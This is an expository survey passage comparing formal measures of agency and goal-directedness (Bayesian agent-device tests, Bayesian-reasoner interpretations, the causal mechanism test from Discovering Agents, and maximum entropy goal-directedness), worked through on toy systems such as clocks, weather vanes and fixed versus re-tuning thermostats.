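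If the class of devices is too narrow, the test can also give absurd results. When devices read only E, no rule fits the clock, because the same coin result sometimes comes before a 0 and sometimes before a 1. The agent hypothesis then wins because no device fits, even though the clock has no effect on the coin. Orseau and colleagues prevent this by allowing devices to make errors.

To make the prior depend less on the observer, they suggest weighting every rule that a computer can follow by 2^(−L), where L is the length of its program in bits. This weighting, called the Solomonoff prior, favours simple rules, so useless extra inputs do little harm. But a program that works out the best actions for any goal is itself a device, so an observer can rewrite any agent as a device by adding the goal to that program. This adds the same length for every goal, which puts a fixed upper limit on the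 odds for "agent", whatever the record.

Orseau and colleagues also consider a speed prior, which penalises slow programs as well as long ones. This prior penalises a device for the time it spends planning but does not penalise an agent, so almost anything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest a weight of 2^(−2L) for a goal whose description is L bits long. They offer the factor of two in the exponent only as an example, and another factor could change the result in close cases.

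The Bayesian test produces a subjective probability, which reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) likewise concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It criticises tests based on behaviour and tests based on a system's internal workings, and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. The Bayesian test at least makes its assumptions explicit, and two observers who use the same hypotheses, weights and record must get the same answer.

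Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the test to distinguish an agent that fails in a new setting because it has become incompetent from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. In their definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new setting but its behaviour has a higher agent average than device average. They calculated both averages in a gridworld. In an arcade game, they trained an agent on levels with a coin at the right-hand end, then placed the coin at random. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

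Both "move right" and "move towards a tall wall" explained this behaviour, and it took further experiments to support the first explanation. An observer could estimate how an agent with a given goal would behave by training one on that goal, but Langosco and colleagues say this is intractable in practice. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes their work as the closest to its own, which instead considers arbitrary variables in a causal model and replaces the ε rule with one based on the principle of maximum entropy.

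### States read as beliefs

The agent-device test uses only outward behaviour, whereas Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) examine a system's internal states in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. They ask whether an observer can assign a belief to each state so that the beliefs change exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The answer is yes or no instead of a probability, because they do not compare this interpretation with a rival one.

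A belief here is a probability distribution b over some hidden variable, whose value is h. The observer also chooses a model m, which gives the probability that the hidden variable changes from h to h' while the system receives the input e. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever input e can take the system from state s to state s',

b(h' | s') = Σ b(h | s) · m(h', e | h) / P(e | s)

The sum runs over h, and P(e | s) is the probability of the input under the belief for state s. If that probability is 0, Bayes' rule is undefined, and Virgo and colleagues allow any belief to follow.

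One example is a counter that goes up by one for one kind of input and down by one for the other. An observer can treat it as working out which of two coins produces its inputs, one that lands heads three times in four or one that lands tails three times in four. If the odds start even, a count of +1 means odds of 3 to 1 for the first coin, and +2 means 9 to 1. Each input changes the count to the number that represents the correct new odds.

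The counter's inputs need not come from a coin. The interpretation depends only on how the counter works, so the beliefs it assigns to the counter can be consistent but completely wrong. The same machine may also have several interpretations. Virgo and colleagues describe another counter that keeps separate totals for the two inputs. An observer can interpret it as estimating the bias of an unknown coin, or subtract one total from the other and use the two-coin interpretation.

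The weather vane passes this test. An observer can say that it believes, with probability 0.9, that the next wind direction will be the one it now shows. When the wind changes, the vane's new position represents the correct new belief. The clock also passes if the hidden variable is a tide that alternates in step with it. The toggle's lamp can represent the belief that the number of button presses so far is odd. Consistent beliefs are therefore not evidence of agency. Virgo and colleagues call such systems reasoners and reserve the word "agent" for systems that also act.

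The faulty clock, which sticks one time in ten, fails the strict test. Whatever its input, it can go from either state to 0 or to 1. Both possible next states must represent the same updated belief, so the only consistent interpretations assign the same belief to every state. Virgo and colleagues prove that this holds for any finite machine in which every input can lead from every state to every other. The result depends only on which transitions are possible, so even one slip in a million disqualifies the clock, though such a rare slip would hardly change its self-prediction. This makes the strict test hard to apply to noisy physical systems, although Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate inference.

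### Goals that exist only in the interpretation

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) add goals to the Bayesian test. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a problem in which someone has to act without seeing the full state of the world and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. They define an agent as a system together with an interpretation in which its beliefs update correctly and every action is the best one given those beliefs. The rewards exist only in the interpretation, so the system never needs to receive them.

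To show that such systems exist, Biehl and Virgo use a decision problem with a known solution, which Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that the hidden variable has its first value. The machine takes one action if the number is below 0.1188 and another if it is higher. Biehl and Virgo give the rules for updating the number, which agree with Bayes' rule, and Sondik had already proved that the actions are optimal.

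The weather vane also counts as an agent under this definition. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the vane shows the latest wind direction. The vane's state represents a correct belief about that direction, and its position earns the maximum reward. The small agent-device test gave odds of 64 to 1 against "agent", but only because all four of its goals concerned the wind itself. If the observer adds "show the latest wind direction" as a fifth goal, the agent average rises to about 1/5, and the odds become about 3 to 1 for "agent".

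The actions in an interpretation do not have to be real either. Biehl and Virgo note that even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences the hidden variable. An observer could say that the vane believes it steers the wind. The agent-device test is stricter because the observer works out the best actions from a model of their effects.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) extends the same approach to systems that keep something within bounds. An observer first decides which joint states of system and environment are good. The system is a good regulator if there is some non-empty collection of good states that the pair never leaves once it is inside. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can then interpret the system as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. These beliefs are lists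 of possibilities without probabilities, and they may be trivial, so the theorem also covers simple robots that do their job with no apparent model of the world. Both the beliefs and the standard of what is good depend on the observer as much as on the system.

The one-bit thermostat is a poor example of a regulator. Without noise, the heater and room pass through all four of their joint states in turn, so they stay within the good states only if all four are good. By contrast, if the heater is stuck on and the room is hot, both stay that way forever. An observer who wants the room hot would therefore count the stuck thermostat as a good regulator and attribute to it the belief that the room is hot.

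### A goal for every deterministic system

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) returns to outward behaviour and considers every goal and environment an observer might imagine. It calls an imagined environment with a success signal a teleo-environment. The system doesn't see the signal, and its supposed aim is to make success occur at least once. If no other behaviour would have a better chance of achieving this in that environment, the observer may describe the system as an ideally rational agent with that goal and a belief in that environment.

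Every system meets this definition, if only trivially. For example, if success is impossible, all behaviours are equally good. McGregor and colleagues therefore also ask when a system's behaviour is the only optimal one for some goal. They prove that this is possible for all deterministic systems and no others. For any deterministic system, an observer can imagine an environment where any departure from its actual behaviour makes success permanently impossible. The clock can then be interpreted as believing that it must tick exactly as it does or fail forever. A random system cannot be uniquely optimal because its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, and if the mixture is optimal, so are its parts.

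In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether tests like that of Orseau and colleagues can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle. The small version of the test shows how serious the problem is. Suppose the observer adds 16 goals to the original four, one for following each of the 16 device rules, and gives all 20 the same weight. The clock's odds of 64 to 1 for "device" shrink to about 5 to 4, and watching it longer barely changes them. The thermostats' odds of 4 to 1 for "agent" shrink to 8 to 5.

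Orseau and colleagues have a partial defence because their test can give goals different weights. The goal "follow this rule" takes at least as long to describe as the rule itself, so a prior that favours short descriptions gives that goal little advantage over the device explanation. McGregor and colleagues have no such weighting. They acknowledge that their framework shows which goals and beliefs an observer may attribute to a system, but not which attributions are more natural or useful, a distinction Dennett considered essential.

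McGregor and colleagues also prove that an observer can always update the beliefs attributed to an ideal agent by applying Bayes' rule as if success had not yet occurred. They call this value-laden filtering, because the new belief depends on the goal as well as on the evidence. Suppose a lost hiker sends a distress call that gets through nine times in ten, but cannot tell whether it did. If the goal is for at least one signal to reach someone, the hiker should now do whatever would help if the call had failed, such as lighting a fire. An observer who explains only this later behaviour could say that the hiker is certain the call failed, even though it probably got through. The observer can also keep to ordinary Bayesian updating by choosing an equivalent environment in which success can occur only once.

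McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits on an agent's abilities may help identify the more natural descriptions. They use a version of the absent-minded driver, a problem from decision theory. In a simple form, a driver must leave a motorway at the second of two identical exits but cannot remember having passed the first. A driver who always leaves takes the wrong exit, and one who never leaves misses both. A driver who tosses a coin at each exit succeeds one time in four, and no other strategy does as well without memory. If the observer also considered drivers who remember, no goal would make this random behaviour the only optimal one.

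## How does a causal test judge the same systems?

The Bayesian test could separate the fixed thermostat from the re-tuning one only if somebody happened to swap the heater for a cooler while the data were being recorded. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition on such changes. It proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe, however, would not grow if the pipe were wider.

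The rock example is also an objection to the agent-device test, which may count something as an agent because its behaviour happens to suit a goal. Kenton and colleagues add that the test is of little use when a system can do only a few things, because no goal can shorten a description that is already very short.

### Variables and their mechanisms

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. Kenton and colleagues give each variable a second node, its mechanism, which specifies how the variable depends on the variables with arrows into it. In Krakauer and colleagues' notation, φ is the mechanism of S' and ψ is the mechanism of E'.

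They also allow arrows between mechanisms, which much causal research rules out. For example, altitude affects air temperature in the same way however mountainous a country is. But a decision rule may change when the consequences of the decision change.

In their simplest example, a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares chooses to go left or right (D). Its position (X) matches the choice with probability 0.75. Otherwise, the mouse slips on ice and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The arrows run from D to X and from X to U. The mechanism of D is the mouse's rule for choosing, the mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism of U is the probability that the cheese is on the right.

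A mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and a mouse that goes left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten and the mouse learns of this, it will go left instead. It will also go left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose. The experimenter therefore draws an arrow from each of the other two mechanisms to the mechanism of D.

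The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, so Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining many rounds of the same game. A change to a mechanism lasts through all the rounds, and the experimenter records the mouse's choices after it has finished learning. Setting an ordinary variable, for example by carrying the mouse to the left-hand square, affects only one round, so the mouse cannot adapt to it.

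### From arrows to decisions and utilities

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the ice matters to it only because of the cheese. To make this distinction by experiment, Kenton and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Vary one variable or mechanism, hold all the others fixed except one, and see whether that one changes. Repeating this for every pair gives all the arrows.
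2. For each arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, cut W off from everything it affects. If the mechanism of V still responds, W matters for its own sake.
3. Restore those effects and cut V off from everything it affects. If the mechanism of V stops responding, V was adapting for the sake of its consequences.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities joined by such arrows belong to the same agent.

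If the mouse's position (X) no longer affects whether it gets the cheese (U), the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice, so X is not a utility. U has no effects to remove, so the mouse still responds to where the cheese is. If the mouse's choice (D) no longer affects its position, that response also stops. The procedure therefore labels D a decision and U a utility, and leaves X as an ordinary chance variable.

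Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct labels under five assumptions. Every connected group of decisions and utilities must belong to a single agent and include at least one of each. Agents must choose optimally in every situation, whatever the experimenter changes. If several rules are equally good, an agent must always pick the same one. Only a decision may adapt for the sake of its consequences. And the experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its inputs in any deterministic way.

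Optimal choice is a strong assumption, since a real mouse may be slow to learn or too frightened to move. The assumption that only decisions adapt for the sake of their consequences is close to the definition of an agent. The proof therefore shows that the procedure is consistent with the definition, not that the definition matches what people mean by an agent. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) works with similar graphs in the other direction, starting from an assumption about how rational agents choose and deriving the arrows into a decision rule.

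Under weaker conditions the procedure still finds the decisions, but it may also label other variables as decisions. Kenton and colleagues show that it can miscount agents when agents and utilities do not form separate groups. If a robot and a human share a utility, the procedure treats them as one agent. If each of two agents affects only the other's utility, it can miss one of them.

### Swapping the heater for a cooler

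For the one-bit systems, the experimenter changes what the system's state does to its environment, waits, and looks at the system's rule again.

| System | Change to the world | Rule afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | The coin now lands as the clock shows | S' = not S, as before | Fails |
| Weather vane | A fan makes the wind follow the vane | S' = E, as before | Fails |
| Toggle | A machine presses the button whenever the lamp is on | S' = S xor E, as before | Fails |
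| Thermostat stuck on | A cooler replaces the heater | S' = 1, as before | Fails |
| Fixed thermostat | A cooler replaces the heater | S' = not E, as before | Fails |
| Re-tuning thermostat | A cooler replaces the heater | S' = E instead of S' = not E | Passes |

To pass fully, the re-tuning thermostat must also stop adapting when its switch no longer affects the room. Its description doesn't cover this case, but if it then goes back to its factory rule, the procedure labels its next state as a decision and the next temperature as a utility. We can't tell from the utility label which temperature the thermostat favours.

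The test also excludes two systems that scored well on earlier measures. The clock with a dial sent more influence than it received, but it ticks as before if someone rewires the dial to show the opposite. Two units that copy each other had a capacity of 1 bit in both directions, but if one of them starts to invert its input, the other keeps copying.

These results differ because the experimenter intervenes on different things. For causal autonomy, interventional information flow and empowerment, the experimenter sets a state or an action and leaves φ and ψ unchanged. For the mechanism test, the experimenter replaces ψ and checks whether φ changes too. Even from a complete record, the exoplanet visitors could learn only what φ is under the existing ψ, not what it would become if ψ were replaced.

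*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) extends the approach of setting states by disturbing both the system and the environment and measuring how each responds to the other. It equates agency with properties of this interaction, such as asymmetry, persistence and selectivity, rather than with the interaction itself. Its measure would give both thermostats the same result, as would the other measures based on setting states.

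### The thermostat and its designers

Kenton and colleagues accept that an existing thermostat fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so they say the thermostat together with its design process passes. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is frozen after training, but training in a different world would have produced a different policy. They consider this an important insight because simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

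This is a reasonable description of the designers and their product, but it doesn't change the result for the device on the wall. It also lets many other things pass. A weather vane and its maker would pass, because the maker would mount the arrow the other way round if people commonly read its tail as its head. The rock in the pipe would pass too if a plumber had chosen it for its size.

Kenton and colleagues give a similar example, in which a blueprint determines how a factory builds a thermometer, and the thermometer determines whether the reading is correct. If the convention for measuring temperature changed, the designer would draw a different blueprint, so the procedure labels the blueprint a decision and the correct reading a utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if a modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if the modeller instead leaves out the reading. Kenton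 and colleagues conclude that these labels make sense only relative to the variables in the model.

Whether to include the design process depends on what someone wants to predict. For a tenant whose landlord has just installed a cooler, the design process is irrelevant, because the thermostat won't be redesigned and will keep a cold room cold. But if a company retrains a system regularly, leaving out the training would be a mistake. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proposed training a content recommender on clicks predicted by a model of each user, so that it would have no incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers often build such a model from past data on users. If people began to react differently to recommended content, the model's predictions would change, and so would the policy trained on them. The recommender and its training would then adapt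 to how its recommendations change people's opinions, which suggests that the recommender influences those opinions in a goal-directed way.

### A fixed rule with a longer memory

The re-tuning thermostat faces a different objection. Suppose it stores one more bit, M, which is 1 if the room usually gets hot after the device comes on and 0 if it usually gets cold. Its rule is S' = not E when M is 1, and S' = E when M is 0. The swap changes M, just as a cold night changes E, but the rule stays the same. If M is one of the variables in the graph, no mechanism responds to the swap, so the re-tuning thermostat fails along with the fixed one.

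Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make this point about adaptive systems in general in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. A policy that assigns an action to each input is adaptive in that its output changes with its input, but fixed in that it always gives the same output for the same input. They argue that an observer must first decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation, and that this choice is arbitrary.

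In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, Matt MacDermott and colleagues similarly object that *Discovering Agents* does not define what makes a variable a mechanism. If a modeller treats the location of the cheese as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, the procedure finds no agent. Kenton wrote in a forum comment that he expects some agency to remain when a modeller merges variables, though he had no results on this. The re-tuning thermostat looks like a counterexample, since it counts as an agent only when the graph leaves out M.

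One reply is that a fixed rule for every circumstance would be impossibly long. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that in any complex setting, a system could not feasibly look up each action in a table instead of working it out from a model of the world. It cites a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that a system able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its world. This may be a good answer for animals and robots, but it doesn't work for the thermostat, because its table has only four lines.

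A better reply is that the thermostats still differ after M is added to the graph, but the difference is now a path through M. The swap changes how the room responds, the room's response changes M, and M changes what the device does at a given temperature. The fixed thermostat has no such path. To test for it, an experimenter can change what the device does to the room, leave time for learning, and see whether the device acts differently at the same temperature. The result is the same whether M is treated as part of the rule or as an input.

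Kenton and colleagues do something similar with a program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines. Its choice in the second round depends on its choice and winnings in the first. When they remove the first round's variables from the graph, the path through those variables becomes an arrow between mechanisms.

The restated test still needs the check for consequences. Suppose a cooler makes moisture condense on its thermostat's contacts, and the contacts jam. The thermostat now acts differently at the same temperature, but the jam serves no purpose. If the experimenter disconnects the cooler and lets damp weather into the room, the contacts will jam anyway. The thermostat was therefore responding to damp rather than adapting to the effects of its actions.

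Passing the test does not require much intelligence. According to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), a thermostat is not a true agent because it only reacts and has no internal dynamics for evaluating alternatives. The re-tuning thermostat need not evaluate alternatives either, since one stored bit is enough to pass the test. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition but also requires that a system can represent how actions and outcomes are related. Whether M counts as such a representation is debatable, but it records the one relationship that matters here.

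The choice of variables can also change the number of agents. In a common reinforcement learning design, an actor chooses actions that a critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward. The procedure finds two agents, neither of which has the reward as its utility. When Kenton and colleagues leave out the system's inner workings, they get one agent that pursues the reward. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, justify the simpler graph with a formal account of when a coarse causal model faithfully represents a detailed one.

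Jørgensen and colleagues also exclude the trivial case of a goal that every rule serves equally well. They call an agent non-trivial only if its rule differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The fixed thermostat is only a trivial agent, because its rule is the same whether it controls a heater or a cooler.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The mechanism test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott and colleagues wanted a matter of degree, and their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the extent to which a goal helps predict what a system does. An observer who knows the goal predicts action d in situation s with probability

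p(d | s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β · U(d′, s))

Here U(d, s) is the expected utility of the action, and the sum runs over all available actions d′. The number β stands for competence. At 0 the prediction is a random choice, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. Among all the ways of behaving that achieve a given average utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. With n available actions, the score for a single decision is

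MEG = max over β of the average of [ ln p(d | s) − ln(1/n) ]

The average is over the system's actual behaviour, so the score is the improvement over guessing at random. For several decisions, the score is the sum of the improvements, and U must also take later decisions into account.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes towards it eight times in ten. Finding the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best β is ln 2, which gives a predicted probability of 0.8 that the mouse goes towards the cheese, and the score is 0.19 in natural units, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, or 1 bit, and so does one that always runs away from it, because β can be negative. Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. A system that cannot affect the outcome always scores 0.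 When the goal is unknown, the observer takes the highest score over a class of possible utilities.

The clock, the vane and the toggle score 0 if the goals concern only the environment. Both working thermostats score 1 bit per step, because the goal of changing the temperature predicts their behavior perfectly. But the stuck thermostat also scores 1 bit for the goal of a hot room, and the clock with a dial scores 1 bit for the goal of keeping the dial changing. MEG requires influence, which these systems have, but it does not test whether they would adapt.

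MacDermott and colleagues recognise that the score covers only the conditions in which the system runs. They suggest that changing those conditions, as in the mechanism test, might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work. To try this on the thermostats, suppose that half the record comes from a room with a heater and half from a room with a cooler, and that one utility for the temperatures and one β must fit both halves. The re-tuning thermostat still scores 1 bit. The fixed and stuck thermostats score 0, because any goal that makes their actions likely with the heater makes the same actions equally unlikely with the cooler. A thermostat that used the right rule only nine times in ten, with either device, would score 0.531 bits, an intermediate result that a yes-or-no test cannot give.

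The paper's experiments used a grid of 4 × 10 squares, with a cliff along the top and a goal in the top right corner. An agent that acted at random one step in ten scored 2.4 with respect to the environment's actual reward and 26.1 with respect to the best utility a neural network could find. When half its steps were random, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9.

The next experiment enlarged the goal. For agents that acted optimally, the score for the real reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. An easy goal is weaker evidence of purpose because many ways of behaving achieve it. The score for the best utility found stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its route better than the real one. With one goal square, the search reached only 34.3, less than the 37.8 for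 the real reward. The search can miss the best utility, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest possible score.

The choice of variables matters here too. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score if the goal may refer to the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be informative. They also point out that the score may be misleadingly low if the measured variables omit the one the system is pursuing.

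Incompetence can also look like a lack of purpose. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. The score is 1 for full use and 0 for performance no better than chance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks will not build the tallest possible tower, but it can still score 1 if it does its best with poor measurements. A score above 1 means the researchers misjudged the model's abilities.

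*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changes the agent's surroundings instead. The agent it tested coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The study also examined the agent's internal activity for information about the goal, before and after the agent reasoned about what to do. This information could be present even when the agent failed at the task, so a score based only on behaviour would miss it.

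## Why do the verdicts differ on one and the same system?

The Bayesian test favours "agent" for the fixed thermostat by 4 to 1, while the mechanism test finds no agent. The table below shows how often the tests give different verdicts. It covers the five one-bit systems and a thermostat that is stuck on. All information scores are in bits and use histories of one step.

| System | A* | A | T(E→S) | T(S→E) | Empowerment | Agent-device odds | Mechanism test |
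|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 to 1 for device | Fails |
| Weather vane | 0.531 | 0 | 0.469 | 0 | 0 | 64 to 1 for device | Fails |
| Toggle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 64 to 1 for device | Fails |
| Fixed thermostat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 4 to 1 for agent | Fails |
| Re-tuning thermostat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 4 to 1 for agent | Passes |
| Thermostat stuck on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 | Even | Fails |

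The odds of 64 to 1 apply after ten steps and double with each further step. The stuck thermostat's empowerment score depends on the assumption that its switch still works, so that someone could turn the heater off. The thermostat's first four scores are all 0 because its state never varies, and a constant can't carry information.

No two columns are enough to separate all six rows. It takes at least three, for example A, T(E→S) and the mechanism test.

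### Ties and splits

The clock has the highest possible autonomy, 1 bit on both A* and A, but fails every test of influence or purpose. A working thermostat scores 0 on both autonomy measures but 0.531 bits on empowerment, where the clock scores 0. Autonomy and empowerment therefore rank the two devices in opposite orders. Two scales for the same quantity, such as Celsius and Fahrenheit, would agree on the order, so either autonomy and empowerment measure different things or one of them gives the wrong result for one of the devices.

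The vane and the thermostat both score 0 on A because the present wind or temperature determines what each will do next. Their transfer entropies differ in the table, but if the observer takes two steps of history into account, both systems receive 0.469 bits and send none. Their empowerment differs because the heater warms the room, while the vane doesn't affect the wind.

The record alone doesn't justify that separation. Suppose somebody cuts the heater's cable, and a boiler elsewhere now sets each temperature, nine times in ten, to the opposite of the one two steps earlier. The thermostat still switches in response to the room, and the record of S and E has the same statistics as before. A researcher who assumed that only S and E matter would still calculate an empowerment of 0.531 bits. The correct value is 0, as the researcher would discover by operating the switch by hand.

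The working and stuck thermostats have the same empowerment but different transfer entropy, which is 0 in both directions for the stuck one. Their Bayesian odds also differ, because device rules explain the stuck thermostat's repetitive record as easily as goals do, which makes its odds even. Goals explain the stuck device no worse than the working one. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al.) points out that an observer can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° as having the goal of setting it to 20°.

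The fixed and re-tuning thermostats have the same entries in six columns and differ only in the last.

### What goes into each test

No test can distinguish two systems that give it the same inputs. A*, A and transfer entropy depend only on how often each combination of states follows another during normal operation. The fixed and re-tuning thermostats produce the same frequencies as long as the heater stays in place, so they must get the same score on each measure.

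Empowerment depends only on the environment's rule, ψ, which is the same for the working and stuck thermostats. The two thermostats differ only in φ, the rule for the device itself.

The agent-device test combines the record with a model of the environment and a list of possible rules and goals. These are enough to tell a working thermostat from a stuck one, but telling the fixed thermostat from the re-tuning one also requires a record that includes a swap.

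The mechanism test compares φ before and after a change to ψ, so it separates the re-tuning thermostat from all the other systems. It isn't a more sensitive version of the other tests, because it doesn't distinguish the fixed thermostat, which responds to the room, from the stuck one, which responds to nothing. Both fail in the same way, as do the clock, the vane and the toggle.

Some ties come from the formula instead. The vane and the thermostat leave different records and have different values of A*. They tie on A because A measures only what the system's state adds once the environment is known, which is nothing in both cases.

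The maximum entropy score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* can depend heavily on which states a system visits. Two agents that would act identically almost everywhere can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different places. For example, two mice might have the same habits except that one turns left at the entrance, into a room with cheese at the far end, and the other turns right, into a room where every move is equally good. Only the first mouse would seem to be pursuing a goal.

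### Tossing a coin for the heater's direction

The tie between the fixed and re-tuning thermostats may look like a limit of information theory, since every score in bits misses the difference. But all those scores assume that the device in the room is a heater. Suppose instead that a fair coin decides whether it is a heater or a cooler. Call the outcome D, for direction, and let R be the rule that the thermostat follows once it has had time to settle. The information between them is

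I(D; R) = H(R) − H(R | D)

The re-tuning thermostat follows S' = not E with a heater and S' = E with a cooler. The two rules are equally likely, so H(R) is 1 bit. The direction determines the rule, so H(R | D) is 0 and the information is 1 bit. The fixed thermostat always follows the same rule, so both entropies and the information are 0. For a thermostat that settled on the right rule only nine times in ten, the information would be 0.531 bits. If the device is always a heater, D is constant and the information is 0 for all three thermostats.

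An observer who can't open the thermostat to find its rule can use its next state instead and calculate I(D; S' | E), which is also 1 bit for the re-tuning thermostat and 0 for the fixed one. The observer needs to know the temperature as well, because the re-tuning thermostat switches its device on half the time for either direction. Direction and temperature determine its next state only in combination, as the button and the lamp do for the toggle.

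The coin toss has to come after the installation. Suppose a landlord has heaters in half of a large group of rooms and coolers in the other half, and an installer gives each room a fixed thermostat with the matching rule. Across the rooms, direction and rule share 1 bit of information, although no thermostat adapts. If someone then tosses a coin in each room to decide whether to swap the heater for a cooler or vice versa, the information falls to 0. If the landlord instead chooses the devices by coin toss before the installer arrives, the information stays at 1 bit and measures the installer's adaptation. Kenton and colleagues similarly hold that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

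A measurement of 1 bit also doesn't prove that the change in the rule has a purpose. The thermostat whose contacts jam in the damp from a cooler also has one rule for each direction, and so does a thermostat that always settles on the worse rule. The experimenter still has to check for consequences, as in the mechanism test.

Kenton and colleagues relate this kind of dependence to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which many methods in causal machine learning assume. Under this principle, changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. The re-tuning thermostat violates both parts. Swapping the heater for a cooler changes the thermostat's rule, and knowing the rule reveals which device the room has. I(D; R) measures how far the thermostat violates the second part. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle doesn't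 hold for an agent's decision rule, and expect it to fail for sociological data and for data that reinforcement-learning agents generate during training.

One published result resembles the coin calculation. Albantakis gave her evolved networks a task with two changing symbols, whose random meaning corresponds to the coin. The bit of conditional autonomy she found is probably the bit that links this meaning to the network's rule for turning. But it may not be, because a network could also complete the paths with slower strategies that don't require it to remember what the symbols mean.

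### Different properties or failed measurements

The tests in the table may measure different properties. Albantakis sorts her measures into three groups: self-determination, closure from the environment, and agency in the sense of how far a system's internal mechanisms determine its actions. She also cites the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who asks whether internal mechanisms shape a system's response, whether the system generated those mechanisms itself, and whether it can modify them from within. A system can have some of these properties without the others. Both thermostats respond through mechanisms they didn't make, but only the re-tuning one can change the rule it follows. If agency requires several such properties together, as Tsiokos proposes with his three conditions, we shouldn't expect separate tests of them to agree.

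The other reading is that the tests are meant to detect the same property and some fail to detect it correctly. Several of the researchers treat each other's work this way. Orseau and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both define agents, and both start from Dennett. If they mean the same thing by "agent", they can't both be right about the fixed thermostat. Kenton and colleagues say the Bayesian test may misclassify systems that happen to suit a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* in turn objects that a yes-or-no result fits poorly with Dennett's view that agency comes in degrees, and that he justified talk of goals by its usefulness for prediction.

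McGregor and colleagues object that the Bayesian approach assumes agents and non-agents are already well-defined classes. In their view, an observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance toward a system, and there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent.

One way to weigh the two readings is to check whether each score correctly measures what it is meant to measure. As a measure of how much the vane determines its own next state, an A* of 0.531 bits is wrong, because turning the vane by hand makes no difference to where it points next. The empowerment that a researcher would calculate for the thermostat with the cut cable is wrong for a similar reason. The scores for the clock and the stuck thermostat are correct, even though they conflict with others in the table, because the clock has no influence on its environment and the stuck thermostat's heater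 could change the room.

By this standard, most of the disagreements arise because the measures answer different questions, and the clear errors occur when someone uses observational data alone to support a claim about causes. Albantakis takes a similar position. She accepts that autonomy has several aspects, but sees little reason to prefer observational measures to causal ones when a network's mechanisms are fully known. The standard is lenient, though, because every formula answers some question correctly, whether or not that question has anything to do with agency.

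A zero may also mean that the evidence is missing. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* recommends treating its score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, so a low score does not prove that a system has no goal. The first six columns can be read the same way for the re-tuning thermostat. They contain no evidence that it can adapt, because it never had to adapt under the conditions they cover.

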